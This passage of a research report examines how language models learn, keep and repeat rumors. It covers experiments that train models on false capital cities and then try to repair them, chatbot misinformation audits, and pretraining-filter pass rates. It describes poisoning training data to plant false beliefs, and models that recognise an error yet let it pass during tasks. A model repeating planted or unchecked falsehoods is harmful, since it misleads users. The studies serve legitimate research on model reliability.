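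Remembering a claim is also different from believing it. *Debriefing works* tested people a week after researchers had told them that news stories they had seen in an experiment were fake. They were more likely to say they remembered these stories than fake stories they had never seen, but found the ones they had seen less believable. Similarly, a model that can recite a rumor has not necessarily learned to treat it as true.

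### A game that tests what a model does with a fact

Tian and Rizoiu designed a game, Guess the Capital, to test whether a model acts on a false fact it has learned. They first continued training a model on short statements that gave some countries the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A matched control received statements with the true capital in the same places. The main comparison used 1,000 such statements for each of these countries.

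The game uses a board of eight city cards, which show the true capital, the false one and six other cities. The model can't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, so any change in the choice must come from the model's answers.

Each of the seven questions names a different group of four cities, and for any two cities, exactly four questions include one but not the other. Suppose a model correctly answers the three questions that don't separate Paris from Berlin. If one of its other four answers points to Berlin, the rule still picks Paris, but if three do, it picks Berlin. If the four answers split evenly, Paris and Berlin tie with one of the other six cities, and the rule breaks the tie by how strongly the model favored each answer. A model that partly believes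 the false claim can therefore end up with a third city that appeared in neither the true nor the false statements about France.

The researchers also tested the model on the capital directly. They compared the probabilities it gave to the true and false names after phrases such as the start of a simple statement. They trained eight models, each with five random seeds.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct probes | False city chosen in the game (control → false training) | Right city chosen in the game (control → false training) |
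|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
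| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct probes. In the game, however, models trained on the false claim chose the false city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matched controls did. Someone who looked only at the direct probes would greatly overestimate how often these models act on the false claim.

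Part of the gap arises because the direct probe records only which name scored higher, so a narrow lead for the false capital in every country counts as 100% false answers. For the two smallest models, the 1,000 false statements about each country were mixed with 465 true ones. In a related experiment with the same dose, these models' average preference for the false capital was 0.61 and 0.57, where 0.5 means no preference.

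The effect also depends on the form of the question. When the smallest model compared all eight cities directly, it still preferred the false capital 94.5% of the time. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the true capital from the false one, it favored the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for models without false training. The model had learned to complete a sentence with the wrong city, but this only partly carried over to the yes-or-no question.

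Training on false statements also caused errors other than choosing the false city. Gemma chose the false city 10.3 points more often than its control, but its accuracy fell by 26.4 points. Some of the extra errors may come from mixed answers that pointed to a third city. But in a separate run with fewer statements, Gemma also got worse at questions that did not distinguish between the true and false capitals, so part of the loss seems to be a general decline.

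### When a correct answer hides a change

A model can also pass a direct probe and still make worse decisions. When trained on 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in three training runs). The smallest model switched from the right city to the false one on 63 boards, 26 of which came from these cases. For the next smallest, it was 12 of 18. Two models without false training differed in this way on only about three boards at the smallest size and one or two at the next.

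The smallest model still gave the right answer in these cases, but the true capital went from being about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one to only about 1.2 times as probable. A test that only scores answers as right or wrong would miss this loss of confidence, which matters a great deal for calibration.

The steps a model takes to reach an answer can matter too. One model correctly answered the Chilean peso when Tian and Rizoiu asked for Chile's currency, but when they asked it to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 such questions, the answer was about the false city 63 times when the prompt asked for the capital first, and once when it asked only for the final answer. Only four prompts passed the researchers' strict checks that the models otherwise knew the relevant facts, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how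 often.

### Two ways to repair a model

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the damage in two ways. The first was further training on text that left out the false claim, much as a developer might continue training on cleaner data, and the second was training on the true statements. They gave equal amounts of each to models that had been trained on the false claim and models that had not.

The models did not forget the claim when later training left it out. After 2,048 updates on geography statements about other countries, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 of 165. In smaller tests with fresh background text, a Llama model still stated the false claim in 11 of 12 answers, and a Gemma model did so in all 12. The invented facts in Chang and colleagues' experiment faded much more, but their models had seen each one at most ten times. A rumor may therefore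 fade during later training if it was brief, but persist if it filled a large share of the text.

Training on the true facts restored the direct answers, but it could badly damage performance in the game. In the harsher of two experiments, the false statements had replaced all the true ones about the same countries, and each false capital was the real capital of another country in the set. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons, but in the game they chose the right city on 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models that received the same correction without earlier false training scored 88.4%.

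This doesn't mean the models still believed the false claim. Before the correction, the falsely trained models scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game, so the damage appeared only after they trained on the true facts. After the correction, they chose the false capital on just 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" to yes-or-no questions 50.1% of the time when that was correct and 49.0% when it was not, so their answers carried almost no information. They did poorly even on questions that put both capitals in the same group, where it makes no difference which one the model believes.

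Compared with the same amount of training without the true facts, correction lowered accuracy by 27 to 72 percentage points more in the falsely trained models than in the clean ones. Further training alone therefore doesn't explain the damage, and the earlier false training seems to matter. The experiment doesn't show why a correction would disrupt the game so badly.

The effects were much smaller when the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, which is closer to how rumors and accurate reports mix on the web. Correction raised the preference for the true capital to 98.8% of comparisons in models with and without false training. The falsely trained models' accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Correction hurt their accuracy more than the clean models' in some runs and less in others.

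Even here, correction did not fully restore the models' confidence. On a logarithmic scale, the true capital led the false one by 4.5 to 5.1 in the models trained on the false claim, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in the clean models. When told to use the false capital, the models trained on the false claim chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the presence of true statements may not fully explain the milder result.

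The severe result comes from three training runs of one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. The researchers began with nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact, but dropped six because the models played the game too poorly. Llama's clean models also lost much of their ability to play after training on the true capitals, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of false training. The false statements were also far more frequent than an ordinary rumor would be. At 1,000 statements per country, false text made up about 35% of the training tokens for the two smallest models.

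Supplying the right fact in the prompt may be a safer fix. In a small pilot test of one corrected model, this raised correct choices from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised them only to 44. Relying on a model to correct false text by itself is less reliable. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added false information to prompts for questions that the models could otherwise answer. Even when told to correct such errors, the models did so properly only 48.25% of the time and followed the false information 31% of the time.

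### When the number fades but decisions stay wrong

Tian and Rizoiu ran a similar test with real misinformation. They asked three bushfire models 16 questions each about how many people faced charges over deliberately lit fires. They then checked whether each of the 48 replies was above 50 and above 100, as if a decision depended on those thresholds, which gave 96 threshold decisions. The true number, 24, is below both thresholds, while the 183 in the false posts and the 133 that often replaced it are above both.

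In the models trained on false posts, replies giving 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48, while wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. At the end, models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions, and models trained on corrected posts made 48. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models trained on false posts lost the exact number but kept the gist, that it was large.

The controls support only part of this conclusion. The models trained on false posts made more wrong decisions than the others, so the posts seem to have had a lasting effect. But the neutral models' wrong decisions also rose during training, and by more, from 55 to 68, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 23 decisions to 18. The neutral models often answered 133 too, so a large wrong number does not necessarily come from the false story. No model in any group, including those trained on corrected posts, gave the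 true number at the end.

The 96 decisions also come from only three models per group, and each reply counts twice. The decisions depend only on the number, so they do not test whether a model still claims that police arrested people for arson.

### How far the comparison with people goes

A correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that a correction has worked, in people or models. The students could recall that the closet was empty and still blame the paint and gas, just as a model can name the right capital and still choose the wrong city. Researchers can find the false claim's remaining effects only by testing how people or models use the fact later, and they need a control group that never received the claim to measure those effects.

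The students' errors leaned toward the discredited report, while the models in the harsher repair experiment mostly guessed. The report of paint and gas also explained a fire, unlike the name of a capital, which explains nothing, and the continued influence effect in people depends on this causal role. The bushfire story is closer to the paint and gas report because it offers a cause for the fires, but Tian and Rizoiu used the corrected posts only on separate models that had not already learned the story.

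Another difference is that people forget corrections over days or weeks, whereas a model's weights change only when someone trains it again. For people, a correction necessarily follows the claim it corrects, but a model pretrained on shuffled data may train on a fact-check before the rumor. A delay of several hours between a rumor and its correction online therefore has no direct equivalent in a single training run, although it affects how much text on each side ends up in the corpus.

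The repair experiments also used an easy kind of correction, in which every true statement named the right capital. None was just a denial, such as "Berlin is not the capital of France." Many early corrections of rumors are only denials, because nobody yet knows the right answer. In people, a denial works less well than an alternative explanation, but these experiments did not test whether the same is true when training a model.

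## How do current assistants answer questions about unconfirmed or disputed events?

When a user asks directly about a false news story, current assistants usually reject it. In an audit from July 2026, six popular chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Failure rates in other audits range from about 25% to 90%, mostly because the audits use different questions and count different things as failures. Nearly all the audits test claims that have already been disproved, so they reveal little about how assistants handle unsettled rumors. They also can't show whether an error came from training, a web search or the wording of the question.

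### Chatbots against search engines

The July audit appears in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR, an American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, which gave 180 answers.

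When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. This is close to the ideal answer to a rumor because it describes the state of the evidence.

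NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. If an answer did only some of this, NPR called it "muddled" and treated it as a kind of failure. For example, Meta AI wrongly said that the magazine Le Point had published a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

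To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the claim, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. By this measure, chatbots did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google showed a summary for all but three questions and Bing for under half, so their results cover different sets of questions.

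### Breaking news, before and after a fact-check

Models make many mistakes about pictures and videos that have just gone viral. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models on claims it was checking. Its reporters asked the models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their article, then asked again afterwards. In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

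Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned a picture or video. Grok said that a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv during an Iranian missile attack, and made the same mistake about a fire near Glasgow Central Station. ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, and named a street, a date in October 2024 and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first. Readers would probably take that much detail as a sign that ChatGPT had checked the footage.

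Models also made false denials. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Full Fact had earlier found that Grok misidentified a video of a London rally, which the Metropolitan Police had shared, as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest.

Grok was wrong about 23 of the 33 claims, ChatGPT about nine, and at least one Gemini model about 21. This is not a fair ranking, since Full Fact tested three Gemini models but only one version each of Grok and ChatGPT.

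OpenAI and Google both objected to the test. Full Fact had tested the models through a developer interface, which may behave differently from the consumer apps, and OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the website presumably had access to the published fact-checks. Full Fact's test also included Gemini 3.1 Pro, then part of Google's newest generation, which was wrong about seven of the 33 claims.

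The second round of questions shows how much a new web page can change an answer. Every model that had treated a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real answered correctly after the fact-check appeared, and several models cited Full Fact's articles in other corrected answers. Five of the six errors in this round repeated earlier ones. In the sixth, Grok no longer misquoted Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

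None of these tests asked a chatbot how sure it was, so they don't measure calibration. The nearest evidence is about how confidently chatbots word their answers. The German broadcaster DW describes a March 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center, in which eight AI search tools failed to identify the source of news excerpts in 60% of cases, and Grok failed in 94%. The Columbia Journalism Review, which published the test, was particularly concerned by the "alarming confidence" of the wrong answers.

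### Why the audits disagree

A chatbot's failure rate can vary several-fold with the wording of the questions. NewsGuard's *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted* (2026) reports that in French, Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, repeated false claims in response to 1 of 10 innocent questions, 7 of 10 leading questions and 9 of 10 "malign" prompts, which imitate someone trying to produce propaganda. The failure rate is 10% with innocent questions alone, 40% with innocent and leading questions (the combination used in NPR's test), and 57% with all three types.

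NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this mix on the grounds that all three kinds of user exist. That supports testing all three, but it is a poor reason to combine the results in one number. A chatbot that writes a false article on request has failed to refuse a harmful task, but it may still answer correctly when someone asks whether the story is true.

According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. The Decoder reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period because chatbots with live web search stopped refusing. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* for June 2025 gives an intermediate result from 330 answers.

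| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim | Repeated it, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

In NewsGuard's audits of chatbots, the rate of false answers nearly doubled, but the rate of correct ones also rose, from about 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with a refusal. For somebody following a breaking story, a false answer is usually worse. NewsGuard tests different claims in each audit, so some of the change may come from harder claims.

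More recent results are similar. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a false-answer rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots tested on ten claims. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots on ten claims again in May, but the public summary in *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no overall rate. Rates also differ widely between products. In August 2025, Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims 57% of the time, Perplexity 47% and Gemini 17%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

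Some of the highest failure rates come from audits that define failure more broadly. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers 3,136 prompts and four chatbots, and reports that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections were flawed. A flaw could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

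In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, which took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. The last figure is the most relevant to rumors, but it covers questions about news in general and includes outdated information as well as invented facts.

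Assistants probably also repeat more false claims about recent subjects. NewsGuard attributed the high rate of false answers in June 2025 to a run of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on long-running subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. More common problems were outdated facts, answers that changed between days, and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. The day-to-day changes are also a reason for caution about single errors in any audit, since the same model may answer correctly the next time.

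The people who run an audit choose its claims. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. The British government's AI Security Institute instead studied people who researched political issues with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. The study covered one country during one election. Its results don't contradict the audits, because a chatbot can be useful on most questions and still fail on a viral falsehood.

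Every story in the NPR and NewsGuard tests is false, so a chatbot that called every story false would get a perfect score. It would do badly on real questions, because Wack and Warren's study of Grok suggests that many of them concern true claims. To measure calibration on rumors, an audit would have to include rumors that later proved true and ask about them before they were confirmed.

### Three ways a rumor can enter an answer

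A rumor can enter an assistant's answer through the model's training data, the pages it retrieves, or the user's own words, and each route needs a different remedy. Filtering the training data does not remove rumors from search results, and an assistant with better search can still accept a rumor that the user repeats.

There is good evidence that rumors enter chatbots' answers through retrieval. Euronews (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, six chatbots stated as fact that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The quote came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio, and several of the chatbots linked to sites in the Pravda network, a Russian propaganda operation. By NewsGuard's count, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims.

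The answers to Full Fact's repeated questions also suggest that retrieval affects what assistants say. A model's weights rarely change within a few days, so when a later answer corrects an earlier one and cites a newly published fact-check, that fact-check is the most likely cause of the change.

However, a link doesn't prove that a claim came from the linked page. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the sources they cited. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story. The sources may have misled Claude, or the harder stories may have had fewer reliable pages to find. Wack told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as they usually are in the first hours of a rumor.

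There is less evidence that training data affects how deployed assistants answer these questions. Grok's denial that Mamdani was mayor may have come from training data older than his term, but Full Fact did not test this. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. That suggests training matters, although the finding concerns corrections, not rumors.

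An audit could separate the effects of training and retrieval by asking about rumors from before and after the model's training cutoff, each with search on and off. The table shows which of the two could supply the rumor in each case.

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Rumor from before the end of the training data | Training | Training or retrieval |
| Rumor from after the end of the training data | Neither | Retrieval |

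The user's wording could supply the rumor in all four cases, so the auditor would also need to vary the question. Even a neutral question such as "did this man do it?" contains the claim, so some questions would need to be open, such as "who did it?" If an assistant with search off answers an open question about an event covered by its training data and names the wrong man, the error probably came from training. It could still be a guess, and the assistant's answers about newer rumors would show how often it guesses.

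People have had more time to correct older rumors, so comparing old and new rumors would not separate the effect of a rumor's age from the effect of training on it. A better test would compare two versions of a model on the same rumors, one trained before they spread and one after. The newer version may be better in general, but an auditor could estimate that improvement from older rumors that both versions had seen.

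No published audit seems to have made this comparison. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, comes closest. It tested how well models judged claims from built-in knowledge alone, with step-by-step reasoning, with web search, and with summaries of relevant PolitiFact fact-checks. Reasoning and web search fell short. With the summaries, the best setup reached a macro F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without them. (Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type of verdict equal weight.) A fact-check's summary normally includes its verdict, so the result mainly shows that models can use the right answer when they are given it. A fact-check is rarely available in a rumor's first hours.

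### When the user supplies the claim

Instruction tuning teaches models to pay attention to the user, which may make them more likely to accept a user's false claims. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 1,464 multiple-choice questions. They gave the models a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer, either as a user message or as an earlier message from the assistant. They counted how often a model switched to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph.

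Five of the six models switched more often when the paragraph came from the user. All four open models were most easily misled by text in the assistant's turn before instruction tuning, but afterward three of them were most easily misled by text in the user's turn.

This shows that the models changed whose words they follow, not that they accept false claims more often overall. The instructions also told the models to answer "based on the document", so some were partly following them. When the instructions added that a model should rely on its own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's rate of switching fell by an average of 69.1 percentage points on one set of questions. GPT-4o mini's fell by 20.1 points, and the open models' rates hardly changed.

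A larger experiment found that instruction tuning usually makes models less likely to accept a user's false statement. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, wrote 3,462 false statements in 19 styles each, such as "The capital of France is definitely London." They placed each statement before two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. A model counted as persuaded only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. The analysis covered 16 models and included only facts that each model had learned.

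Most instruction-tuned models followed the false statements no more often than their untuned versions did, and often less. Larger Llama and Gemma models also followed them less often than smaller ones. Qwen3-8B was an exception, accepting the false statement 18.1 percentage points more often after tuning. The two studies are compatible if tuning makes most models harder to mislead but increases the weight they give the user relative to other sources. The studies also used different models and kinds of text, since Han and colleagues' paragraphs gave arguments and most of Du and colleagues' statements did not.

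The style of a claim consistently affected how much it persuaded models. Averaged across models, commands ("Remember that..."), formal language and appeals to an authority were more persuasive than other styles. Statements with "might", questions, and reports of another person's belief ("My brother believes...") were less persuasive, so a user's hedges do somewhat reduce a claim's effect. But viral rumors often cite an authority, like the post that credited Fox News with naming Charlie Kirk's killer, and this is one of the most persuasive styles.

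Both experiments used settled facts that the models had already learned. When a rumor is newer than a model's training data, the model has no stored answer to compare it with, so without a search it may be easier to mislead than these results suggest.

### Errors that go uncorrected during a task

People also use assistants to write posts, summaries and headlines, and the source material may contain a false claim. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 300 false statements and gave each one to eight models, both alone and within a routine work request that included some background, a required format and an instruction discouraging extra comments. Another language model judged whether each answer corrected the error.

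| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected during a task | Share of its corrections lost during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
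| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

The models' ability to correct an error in isolation poorly predicted whether they would correct it during a task. GPT-5.1 and LLaMA3.1-8B corrected the same share of false statements in isolation, but during tasks GPT-5.1 failed to make almost twice as many of those corrections as LLaMA3.1-8B. An audit limited to questions like "Is this true?" could therefore greatly overestimate how reliable an assistant is when someone asks it to turn a viral post into a news brief.

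The rates probably overstate the risk from any single request. Chen and colleagues wrote up to ten versions of the task for each statement, and the median number of tries before a model let the error pass ranged from one to four across models. Pointing out the error could also have violated the instruction against extra comments, though real users give such instructions too.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models still recognize a false statement during a task but don't act on it. They examined 134 statements that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when shown alone but not during a task. The false words were about as improbable under the model in both settings, with a correlation of 0.96. This is weak evidence of recognition, because an unusual phrase would be improbable in both settings even if the model didn't recognize it as false.

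A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity when it corrected a statement and when it left one uncorrected, then added that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. The correction rate rose from zero to 58.2% without retraining or new facts in the prompt, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed to make the corrections.

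## How much rumor text gets through data filtering, and does stricter filtering help?

Developers discard most web pages before training a model, but none of the standard filters checks whether a page's claims are true. No study seems to have measured how much rumor text gets through overall. The closest estimate comes from a simulation on saved web pages, in which about 4% of test reader comments got through an open pipeline. Stricter filtering could help in principle, since the models that Tian and Rizoiu trained without the false bushfire posts rarely generated the false claim. But developers usually judge filters by general benchmarks, so there is little direct evidence that any practical filter makes a model less likely to repeat rumors.

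### From web page to training text

Developers of open models take most of their text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and publishes the copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report, describes how the Allen Institute for AI turned these pages into training data for its open model Olmo 3. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from crawls up to the end of 2024. Rules and a language filter reduced them to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The institute then used topics and quality scores to decide which of these to train on, and how often. Commercial developers publish far less about their pipelines.

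Graf and colleagues estimated how much comment text survives these steps. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. On saved copies of these pages, they replaced the comments with test comments averaging 37.5 words, then applied the data filters used for Olmo 3. Each percentage in the table is a share of the pages that passed the previous step.

| Step | What it checks | Share that gets through |
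|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Which parts of the page are text, not menus or layout | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | Blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filter | Whether the page is in English | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | How closely the page resembles chosen examples | 47.1% |
| Removal of duplicates | Whether the same page appears more than once | No further loss |

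Extraction tools keep most comments. They keep no advertisements, because ads load only when a browser runs the page's code. In a separate check of over a million advertising slots, Graf and colleagues found no text ads in the saved pages. The rule-based filters remove the largest share of pages, but they target faults that a rumor written in ordinary sentences doesn't have. The language filter removes pages in other languages, whatever their quality.

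Together, the three filters after extraction keep 5.5% of the pages, and 7.2% of pages with their original comments. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality classifier with a score about 300 times the threshold for its topic. The classifier scores the whole page, so a single false comment has little effect on the page's score.

Suppose a rumor appears in the comments of 10,000 pages. At these rates, about 400 of the pages would still contain it after filtering. If all the pages are in English, the language filter should remove few of them, and the number left would be closer to 1,000. This assumes that the other filters remove the same share of pages in every language.

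Multiplying the rates for all the steps, including the 3.4% of pages that have comments, gives about 0.13% of crawled pages. This is the share that would carry a message posted in every comment section, so it is an upper limit for comments, not an estimate of how much rumor text a corpus contains. Graf and colleagues compare it with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 pool.

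The figures in that comparison have different denominators, because the Wikipedia figure is a share of the documents left after filtering. The rules and the language filter kept 15.4% of Olmo 3's documents, so pages with a test comment would make up nearly 2% of what remained at that stage. Counting documents also overstates the importance of comments, since the Wikipedia articles averaged about 550 tokens each.

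These estimates come from one pipeline, and Graf and colleagues made no similar estimates for news articles. An article that retells a rumor is probably more likely to get through filtering than a page with comments, because it is long, well formed and written in a style that quality classifiers tend to score highly.

### Rewriting keeps most claims

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters, asking GPT-4o mini to rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of 257.

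Rewriting therefore removes text that looks strange much more reliably than text that is false or one-sided. It could also make a surviving rumor look more trustworthy by making it read like an encyclopedia entry. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten pages, so the effect on the models' answers is unknown.

A page's writing style also affects whether it passes a filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia style without changing their information. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a passing score of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. Developers normally rewrite pages after filtering,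 so their rewriting doesn't affect which pages pass, but a rumor originally written in an encyclopedic style gets the same advantage.

### Quality scores and factual reliability

A quality classifier is a small model that scores pages by how closely they resemble examples its developers consider good. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mostly chatbot conversations and instruction data, along with answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The comparison examples were ordinary web pages. The score also affects how often a page appears in the training data. In one example from the technical report, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. A well-written article that repeats a rumor could therefore appear seven times, even after the developers remove all its duplicates.

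In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which favored text resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that raters considered factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets that raters considered unreliable. Scores did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.085). With so many articles, a p-value this close to the significance threshold means any difference was small.

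Topic, length and style had much clearer effects. In opinion pieces from US school newspapers, writing about Donald Trump and the presidential election raised the score by 35 percentage points compared with writing about food. Doubling the length raised it by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. A long, impersonal article about an election rumor would therefore probably score higher than a short first-person post by an eyewitness. Newer classifiers are trained on different examples, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

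Classifiers raise benchmark scores, but for reasons that have little to do with accuracy about events. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages by topic and format. Filtering with one popular classifier, FineWeb-Edu, raised a small model's average on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. Matching only the classifier's mix of topics and formats, without its scores for individual pages, preserved up to 84% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from training on more of certain kinds of page. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly concludes that classifiers help mainly by removing bad text, and that the text they keep need not be closer to the good examples.

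Some of the improvement on benchmarks may come from test questions that have leaked onto the web. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the classifier behind another common corpus, DCLM, ranked every sample from two well-known benchmarks in its top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, any leaked questions become about 20 times as common in the training data. Even a real gain on these tests would be on questions with settled answers, so it would provide little evidence about rumors.

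### How much social media text do models train on?

Only the developers of open models publish detailed figures on data filtering. *Dolma* (2024), the corpus behind earlier OLMo models, included a separate collection of Reddit posts and comments. Olmo 3's pretraining data has no separate Reddit source, but it includes some forum pages from Common Crawl.

Reddit plays a larger role in Olmo 3's "midtraining", a shorter stage on selected data that follows pretraining. About 5.9% of that stage's 100 billion tokens are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit threads. The developers chose forums on academic subjects, so few of the questions are likely to concern breaking news. They kept this data because it improved benchmark scores by two to three points.

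Commercial developers have better access to social media but publish less about how they use it. Reddit announced agreements in 2024 that give Google and OpenAI access to its posts, and X has used public posts to train Grok. These arrangements don't show what share of the training text comes from either site, or how much of that text remains after filtering.

### Reliable news sites block more crawlers

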